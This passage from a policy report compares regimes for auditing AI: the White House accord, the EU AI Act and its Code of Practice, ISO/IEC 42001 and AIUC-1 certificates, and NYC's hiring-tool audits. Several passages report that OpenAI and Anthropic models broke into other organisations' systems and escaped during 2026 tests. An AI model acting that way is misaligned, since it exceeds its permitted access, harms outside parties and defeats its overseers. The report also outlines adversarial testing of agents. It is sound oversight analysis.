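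However, the auditor can't rely on the tool alone. In the same episode, an earlier search by AI agents had missed the fourth incident. A person has to decide which records the search should cover and check whether any are missing. People should also reread a random sample of the cases the AI dismissed. If they reread 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it wrongly dismissed fewer than about 1%, though 1% of nine million is still about 90,000.

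An auditor who uses Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude could miss any fault that both copies share. A rival developer's model would be more independent, but the auditor might have to send one company's secrets to the other's servers. An open model running on the auditor's own machines would avoid both problems but would be somewhat weaker. Whichever model the auditor uses, AI is likely to save more labour on searching records than on judging what they show. It can find every time someone turned off a safeguard, but a person still has to decide whether the reason was good enough.

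### Will demand produce good auditors?

Events since September support the view that demand for auditors creates supply. Amodei called for embedded evaluators on 12 September, and six days later Anthropic and Accenture announced their investment. OpenAI signed its four agreements two months after that. Before then, a young security researcher who wanted to become a frontier auditor could have joined only a handful of small groups. A large firm with a five-year budget can offer a career and train people who have never worked on frontier models. The Illinois requirement should add to demand because it will continue every year, while a company can leave the accord at any time.

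Demand for audits can also produce low-quality audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design a system of outside AI audits, points to three problems in other fields: auditors lost their independence because the audited company selected or paid them, they struggled to get access, and they had only vague standards to apply. The accord addresses none of these. *Informing Possible Futures* also warns of a race to the bottom in audit markets, and the pollution audits in Gujarat are a clear example of one.

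The short deadline makes this more likely. A company that has hired nobody by mid-December can get a quick signature from a large consulting firm, or spend longer negotiating with a small specialist that wants access to the model's weights and the right to publish. Both meet the deadline, but the first is easier. If several companies choose it, the new firms will learn that customers value speed and a reassuring report, and will train their staff accordingly.

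Which outcome is more likely depends on whether anyone can reject a bad audit. In most established professions, a regulator, a court or a dissatisfied client can. Under the accord, the independent board committee that receives the auditor's report is the most likely to be able to. It could refuse a report that did not disclose what the auditor was unable to see, or pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work. But its members also have a duty to the company's shareholders, who may not want to pay for an audit that finds problems.

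## The European Union: product certificates and outside evaluators for large models

Unlike the White House accord, which relies on promises, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes binding duties and fines. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models behind them. A system built for a sensitive use, such as scoring exams or helping a surgeon operate, must pass a check against the Act's requirements, called a conformity assessment, before it can be sold. An outside certifier sometimes does the assessment.

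General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not get a certificate. Their developers must evaluate the largest ones and reduce any serious risks. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators.

### Which systems need an outside certifier

The Act calls the sensitive systems "high-risk". Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers, the companies that sell such software under their own name, may assess most high-risk systems themselves.

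The Act calls an outside certifier a notified body. A national authority checks the organisation's competence and independence, then notifies the Commission that it is qualified. A notified body may not help design the systems it assesses or offer consultancy that would compromise its independence, but the provider normally chooses and pays it.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
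|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

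If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

The Act might require an outside assessment for a camera that reads people's moods but not for software that screens CVs, even though losing a job offer because of faulty software may do more harm than having one's mood misread. The Act's preamble gives part of the reason: existing certifiers had experience with product safety, but AI carried different kinds of risk, so lawmakers limited outside certification at first. They faced the same shortage of competent auditors that now worries American lawmakers, and dealt with it by letting most companies assess themselves.

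### From the technical file to the certificate

Suppose a company sells software that estimates from callers' voices how angry they are, so that a customer-service centre can give them priority. This is emotion recognition, and the company has no complete set of European standards to apply, so it needs a notified body. (Using the software to monitor the centre's own staff would generally be illegal.) The assessment would go as follows:

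1. The company sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, with people responsible for each.
2. It compiles a technical file. This describes the software's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, its test results and known risks, how people can oversee it, and how the company will monitor it after sale.
3. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the file. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own.
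4. If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data does not meet them, the company has to retrain the software before it applies again.
5. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that appears on many European products, and registers the software in an EU database.
6. The notified body returns periodically to audit the quality management system.

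A provider that assesses itself does the third step alone and gets no certificate. It must keep the file for ten years in case the authorities ask for it, so an outsider may see the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

The notified body has an explicit right to run tests, unlike an Illinois auditor. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, but it leaves the notified body to decide how hard to attack them in tests.

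The certificate identifies the provider and the system and gives the notified body's conclusions and any conditions. It applies to one system for its intended purpose, so the voice software's certificate would not cover the company's other products. It can last up to four years, or five for AI in products with their own safety law, and the notified body can renew it after a new assessment.

### When a change requires a new assessment

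AI software can change a lot in four years, so the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The provider must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could have such an effect, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

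If the voice company described in its file how it would retrain the software every month on new recordings, and set limits on how far the software's accuracy could change, those updates would not need a new assessment. Selling the same software to insurers to help detect fraud would need one, because the purpose would be different. The rule lets companies fix errors quickly, but it depends on the notified body rejecting plans that would permit almost any change.

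The problem is harder for products built on another company's model. If the voice software used a general-purpose model through an online connection, the model's developer could suddenly replace it, even if the voice company changed none of its own code. The new model might recognise anger less accurately in some accents. The voice company could protect itself by keeping to one version of the model or by repeating its accuracy tests before accepting a new one, and a careful notified body would ask which it does.

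### One finished standard and a postponed deadline

Most of the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the voice company cannot tell from the Act how many errors are too many. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement.

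In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The bodies missed the April deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

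By October 2026 one harmonised standard, on quality management, was ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date it took legal effect. The standard helps a company organise its work but does not specify how accurate or secure a system must be. A biometric provider cannot avoid the notified body by following this standard alone, because that would require standards for the system itself.

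Late standards therefore increase the demand for certifiers. Suppose companies want to launch 200 biometric systems, and five notified bodies can each assess 20 a year. If standards let companies assess 150 of the systems themselves, the notified bodies could assess the other 50 in six months. Without standards, they would have to assess all 200, which would take two years.

Setting up certifiers was also slow. The Act's rules on these "notified bodies" have applied since August 2025, but many governments were late in naming the authorities that approve them. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies designated under each EU law. A certifier needs approval for the kind of system it will assess, so the total number of certifiers would overstate the choice available to a biometrics company.

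EU lawmakers dealt with these delays by passing the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12.

Supporters of the delay say companies should not have to comply before anyone can tell them how. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, describes it as a way to get standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. In 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to judge loan applications, also welcomed the extra time.

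More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital changes in November 2025, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that a law once seen as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. The delay will also let more systems escape assessment after the rules begin, because the Act generally exempts systems already on sale by then until their providers significantly change the design.

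The case for delay is strongest where a company needs a certificate from a notified body, because requiring a certificate that nobody can issue would block sales. The case is weaker for CV-screening software, whose provider needs no outside certifier. The provider could already record where its data came from and measure whether the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The Commission could also have written temporary specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late.

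The Commission originally proposed to start the rules once standards were available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. These give companies and certifiers more certainty, because a certifier can hire staff for December 2027 before the standards are finished. But if the standards bodies miss their deadlines again, companies will have to comply before the standards are ready, which the delay was meant to prevent.

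### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as scheduled. They include extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold as in California's AB 1.

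There are no harmonised standards for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the Code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

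Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to assess at least four risks before they release a model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They test the model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders test it. The main terms for these outsiders are:

- **Qualifications.** Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing and experience of evaluating models. They must also have suitable security and agree to protect trade secrets.
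- **Access.** Developers give them adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity and a version with few safeguards, along with the information and computing power they need.
- **Time.** The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
- **Privacy of the tests.** A developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without their permission.

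After release, developers also give some outside evaluators free access to keep looking for problems. The developers send a report that includes any available findings from outside evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Twenty business days would be a clear improvement for the testers who told Axios they now get days instead of weeks. But the work is still an evaluation, not an audit, because an outsider can meet all these terms without checking how the company itself behaves.

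The results may also be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, points of comparison and reports differ. If one company compares its model with an internet search and another with an older model, two reports of "little extra help" could mean different things.

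Most of the large Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and GovAI notes that the Commission draws on the Code when judging what they do instead.

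### When a developer can go without

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant tests of dangerous ability or differ in other ways that could raise the risk. This sensibly saves scarce evaluators for new dangers, but it relies heavily on the developer's own quick tests to detect a difference.

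The Code also excuses a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The search has to start early, and the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it qualified for the exemption.

Without an exemption like this, a shortage of evaluators could block the release of a fairly safe model. But the exemption gives a developer a reason to search badly for evaluators. The developer could offer a low fee, demand a veto over publication or invite applications in December, when the best groups are busy with audits under the White House accord. Nobody suitable would apply, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found no one.

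The AI Office could make this harder by asking to see the terms of the offer and the reasons for rejecting each applicant. If three qualified groups had asked for four weeks and the developer had offered four days, the problem would have been the developer's terms, not a shortage of evaluators. The Office could also keep a list of available evaluators and require developers to contact them before claiming that there were none.

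### How the AI Office wants to judge evaluators

The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The experts gave positive feedback but raised concerns, and suggested changes to the scoring of financial and management independence.

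The Commission wants evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Taken literally, this could rule out anyone the developer pays, including most commercial testers. A weaker reading would allow a fee that is a small part of the evaluator's income and does not depend on the result. Accenture's fee might pass that test, but Accenture also sells Claude to other companies, which should count against its independence.

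An evaluator could also pass on total score despite a serious weakness. If the Office gave up to ten points each for expertise and independence and required a total of 12, an evaluator with ten for expertise and two for independence would pass. Setting a minimum for each would prevent this. The Office's October report gives its current views, which may change.

The Office has also sought advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Such evaluations would suit the Code's broader aims better than a month of testing before release, because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, before customers could use them.

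### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than the maximum of a few million dollars per violation in Illinois.

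The Commission's right to appoint experts matters because they would work for it and not for the developer. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for such evaluations, which would let it require a company to switch off its logging of the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, wanted the rules to specify what kinds of access evaluators could have. This would give companies less room to dispute access after an investigation had begun.

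The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety advice (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A developer that ignores a second request risks a fine.

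In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins that summer. It had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and any changes the companies had made since.

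Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still officially assessing their replies. The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies had a duty to assess risks even during internal research, and failed to meet it. If that argument fails, the EU could have little power over a model a month before release, despite having strong powers over the same model once it is on sale.

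The Commission is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, barely more than METR employs. If a thorough audit takes 25 people, as assumed for the White House accord, the unit could not staff two at once even if it did nothing else.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. The Commission could hire independent experts for some of this work, but it would be choosing from the same small group that developers use for their own evaluations. The experts best qualified to investigate OpenAI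 or Anthropic might be unsuitable because they had recently worked for that company.

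## Private certificates: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Companies can already buy certificates for their AI work, even where no law requires one. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers a particular AI agent, such as one that answers customers and issues refunds. Neither deals in depth with the catastrophic risks that worry lawmakers, but both show how certification works when companies buy it mainly to reassure customers.

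### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls to reduce them, make people responsible for those controls and check that they work. The company lists the controls in a "statement of applicability", which also defines what the certificate covers.

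NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, describes the audit's two stages in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1 the certifier reads the company's documents to learn how the system is supposed to work. In stage 2 it checks whether the company follows its own policies and procedures, by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading a sample of records. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

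Suppose a bank's policy says that staff must investigate every complaint about its chatbot within five days. The stage 1 auditor reads the policy. The stage 2 auditor picks 30 complaints and finds that ten of them took staff three weeks each to investigate. If the auditor treats this as a minor fault, the bank can get its certificate by producing an acceptable plan to fix it. The bank would have to correct a major fault before getting the certificate.

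The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and reviews the whole system again in the third. A surveillance audit can be narrower than a full review, but it has to cover complaints, recent changes and the faults found in the previous audit. The certifier may also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

### The rules for certifiers

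ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) says it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies such as NABCB check certifiers against both.

An auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. The auditor must also have 24 hours of relevant training and have recently completed either ten days of auditing or three management system audits. These requirements are realistic while auditors are scarce, but somebody could meet them without ever trying to break through a model's safeguards.

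The independence rules are stricter than those in the Illinois law. A certifier may not sell its client advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. During the audit, it can point out a weakness but can't recommend a specific solution.

Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. However, the certifier decides what is adequate, and it wants the client's business.

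### Why a certified company can still release an unsafe model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and the certifier doesn't have to test the model. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a safety test and a senior manager's approval before each release. The test shows that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon in 3 attempts out of 100. The manager decides that the benefits justify the risk, records the reasons and approves the release. An auditor would find that the developer had followed its procedure. A good auditor might still object that the developer had assessed the risk badly, but the standard has no threshold for deciding whether the risk was too high.

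An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how a company manages its AI systems but does not test the systems themselves, so the certificate must state that it does not entitle the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. NABCB also notes that the audit does not check legal compliance.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. This doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake, because a company can have a sound procedure for setting up tests and still configure one wrongly.

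### What AIUC-1 requires and tests

In July 2026 AIUC sent the current version of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 51 requirements in force, under the headings of data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements include documents, such as a plan for dealing with harmful outputs, and technical controls, such as limits on the tools an agent can use.

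Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires outsiders to test the AI itself at least every three months. They test for:

- **Resistance to attack.** Testers try to override the agent's instructions or get past its safeguards.
- **Harmful outputs.** These include offensive content, deception and high-risk advice.
- **Outputs beyond the agent's purpose.** A shopping assistant might give healthcare advice, for example.
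- **Risks specific to the product.** The company identifies these in its own list of risks.
- **Hallucinations.** These are false statements that the agent presents as fact.
- **Unsafe use of tools.** Testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or open restricted data.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. An auditor checks the settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay out. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed those limits, because a limit can appear in the settings and still fail in practice.

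AIUC-1 is much weaker on catastrophic misuse. A company must "implement or document guardrails" against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but no requirement specifically calls for outside tests of those guardrails. The security specialist Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in this area. A frontier developer could therefore hold the certificate even if no outsider had tested for catastrophic misuse, the most important risk in its case.

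AIUC carries out most of its certification process itself. According to Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and safeguards, then tests the live system by attacking it. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier could not help a client fix its gaps and then certify it. AIUC also accredits the auditors, so no independent accreditation body oversees the scheme.

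The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter and may update the standard just as often, which suits fast-changing software much better than a three-year cycle does.

### What counts as a pass

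None of the 51 requirements specifies what share of attacks an agent must resist, so a customer can't tell from them what counts as a pass, though the summary of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't".

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its guide doesn't include the number of failures. Even a 99% pass rate would mean about 58 failures, which could range from a slightly rude reply to a leaked medical record. A certified company receives a report with a full breakdown of the results, so a customer should ask to see it.

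### What a customer may infer

BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification and names KPMG Australia among the businesses it has certified to ISO/IEC 42001. If that certificate is still valid, a client can infer that BSI examined how the firm manages AI, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The client can expect the firm to have people responsible for AI risks and a procedure for dealing with problems. The certificate doesn't show that any particular AI tool gives accurate tax advice, or that the scope included the tool used on the client's accounts. BSI certified the firm before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the client could also ask whether later audits followed that standard.

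ElevenLabs's AIUC-1 certificate gives customers more specific evidence about its voice agents: AIUC attacked them thousands of times, an auditor examined the controls around them, and AIUC judged the results good enough. But if a hospital connects one of these agents to its patient records and writes new instructions for it, nobody has tested that combination. AIUC makes the same point about banks, warning that a supplier's certificate does not show that a specific use is properly configured.

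The hospital could get a certificate for its own agent. Limebear writes that companies building on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it had its agent certified in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the testing. Reusing evidence about shared safeguards is sensible as long as the new tests cover everything the company building on the platform has changed.

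Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to certify. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser suggests looking for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

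### Why insurers want tests, and what AIUC sells

Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but AI agents are too new to have many. Tests help an insurer decide which agents to cover and on what terms. Without tests, the insurer couldn't tell which companies had the least reliable agents, and those companies would have the most reason to buy insurance. Repeat tests also help the insurer notice if a company becomes careless after buying cover, or if a new model makes an agent less reliable.

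AIUC sells both the certificate and the insurance that certified companies can buy. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the policies cover up to $50 million in losses and that other insurers back them. ElevenLabs obtained cover for its agents through its certification. AIUC also writes the standard, helps companies meet it and tests their agents. It loses sales of both the certificate and the insurance if its tests are too strict.

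AIUC's founders argue that insurance corrects this incentive, because lenient tests would lead to claims that cost AIUC money. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims, and the other insurers that back the policies may pay most of them. If AIUC earned mainly a commission on each sale, it would be paid at once, while losses from a lenient test might take years to appear and would fall mostly on the other insurers. They would then have a stronger reason than AIUC to want strict tests, and they could hire someone else to repeat a sample of the tests.

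Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, which helps buyers judge the certificate but does not remove the conflict of interest. AIUC also warns that relying on a few providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would have little reason to worry about the largest disasters, because its losses would be capped at the policy's limit. The Illinois law counts an incident with more than $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, and a $50 million policy would cover at most a twentieth of that. Insurance gives the strongest incentive to prevent losses within the limit, such as mistaken refunds and small data leaks.

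### Whether certified systems fail less often

There is no public evidence that systems with either certificate fail less often than systems without one. AIUC-1 is too new to have a long record, and a simple comparison of incident rates would be misleading. If 2 of 100 certified agents had a serious incident in a year, compared with 6 of 100 uncertified ones, certification might have prevented four incidents, or careful companies might have been more likely to seek it. The comparison could also understate the benefit of certification, because a certified company with better logs may notice incidents that others miss.

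A fairer study would randomly choose which of the companies that want the certificate go first, then compare their incidents with those of the companies still waiting. AIUC could already publish agents' test results from before and after it helped fix their safeguards. Better results would show that the agents had improved on the tests, but not necessarily in ordinary use. Insurers will have more direct evidence as claims accumulate, but they may not want to share it with competitors.

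### Security certificates said to lack real checks

Certificates are useful only if someone carries out the checks behind them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of helping hundreds of customers obtain false proof of compliance. Many of the audit reports concerned SOC 2, a framework under which accountants report on how well a company protects its customers' data. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says the main allegations are that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. DeepDelver's *Delve* also alleges that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

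Delve denied the accusations, calling the post "misleading" and saying it contained "a number of inaccurate claims", according to The American Bazaar. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and that several customers announced they were moving to competitors. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator later cut ties with the company and that a class action followed. These events do not prove the allegations.

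The same article describes 493 of 494 leaked reports as nearly identical, down to a shared typing error. The similarity is suspicious, but a template containing the error could explain it. The records behind the reports would be better evidence. For example, a template could not explain why a report said an auditor had checked the accounts of 25 former employees at a company that had only ever employed six people.

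Customers who relied on the reports were unlikely to notice a problem, because they saw the conclusions but not the records. IANS warns that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be vulnerable to similar abuse, since its auditors depend heavily on the client's documents. Accreditation provides some protection, because the accreditation body can send someone to watch an audit. A careless AIUC-1 auditor could not invent the results of the attacks on an agent, because AIUC runs the attacks itself. But customers then have to trust AIUC's testing, and AIUC-1 does not require a second tester to repeat it.

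## New York City hiring tools and large online platforms: what earlier required audits achieved

Two older laws are better evidence of how companies behave when an audit is mandatory than private certificates, which companies buy by choice. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of very large online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, which published their first reports in late 2024. Few employers in New York published an audit. Nearly every platform covered by the EU law did, but the auditors interpreted the law differently and often declined to answer the most contested questions.

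### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such software must get an independent audit of it every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

If a tool screens 600 men and 400 women and selects 240 men and 120 women for an interview, the selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

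American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Two competent auditors with the same data will calculate the same ratio. Nobody could expect such agreement from two verifiers who had to weigh an AI model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. But the ratio doesn't measure whether a tool finds good staff. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for that, yet it would score close to 1 for every large group. The law also doesn't require a ratio for age or disability.

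Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because one decision can change a small group's selection rate substantially. In a group of 15 people, selecting one more raises the rate by almost seven percentage points. However, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly for indigenous groups.

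### Employers who could exempt themselves

For that study, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

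Two employers could use the same software to score applicants out of 100. An employer that rejects everybody below 60 needs an audit, but one that gives the score a weight of 30%, experience 30% and an interview 40% does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and doesn't have to report or justify the decision.

*Null Compliance* is named for the fact that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the people who replaced the tools were, and no audit measures that.

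### Why unfavourable audits stayed private

Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

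The penalties help to explain this. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. An employer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that hiding an unfavourable audit was safer than publishing it, especially if the city was unlikely to notice. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole.

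Publication might have worked better if the city had collected the audits in one database. Employers post them on their own websites, where even trained students often failed to find them. A database would also have let researchers check whether the ratios improved from year to year, and without one nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### One violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This is a poor way to find undisclosed tools, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain.

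New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In the review, published in December 2025, he called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among his criticisms.

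The comptroller's team rechecked 32 companies and found 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The gap came to light only because a second body repeated the department's work. Some of the 17 cases might turn out to be lawful, since employers have so much discretion, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few close calls.

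### How Europe audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes it much clearer who needs an audit. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. By December 2025, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report, and anyone could tell from the list that these were missing. In New York, outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is missing one or is exempt.

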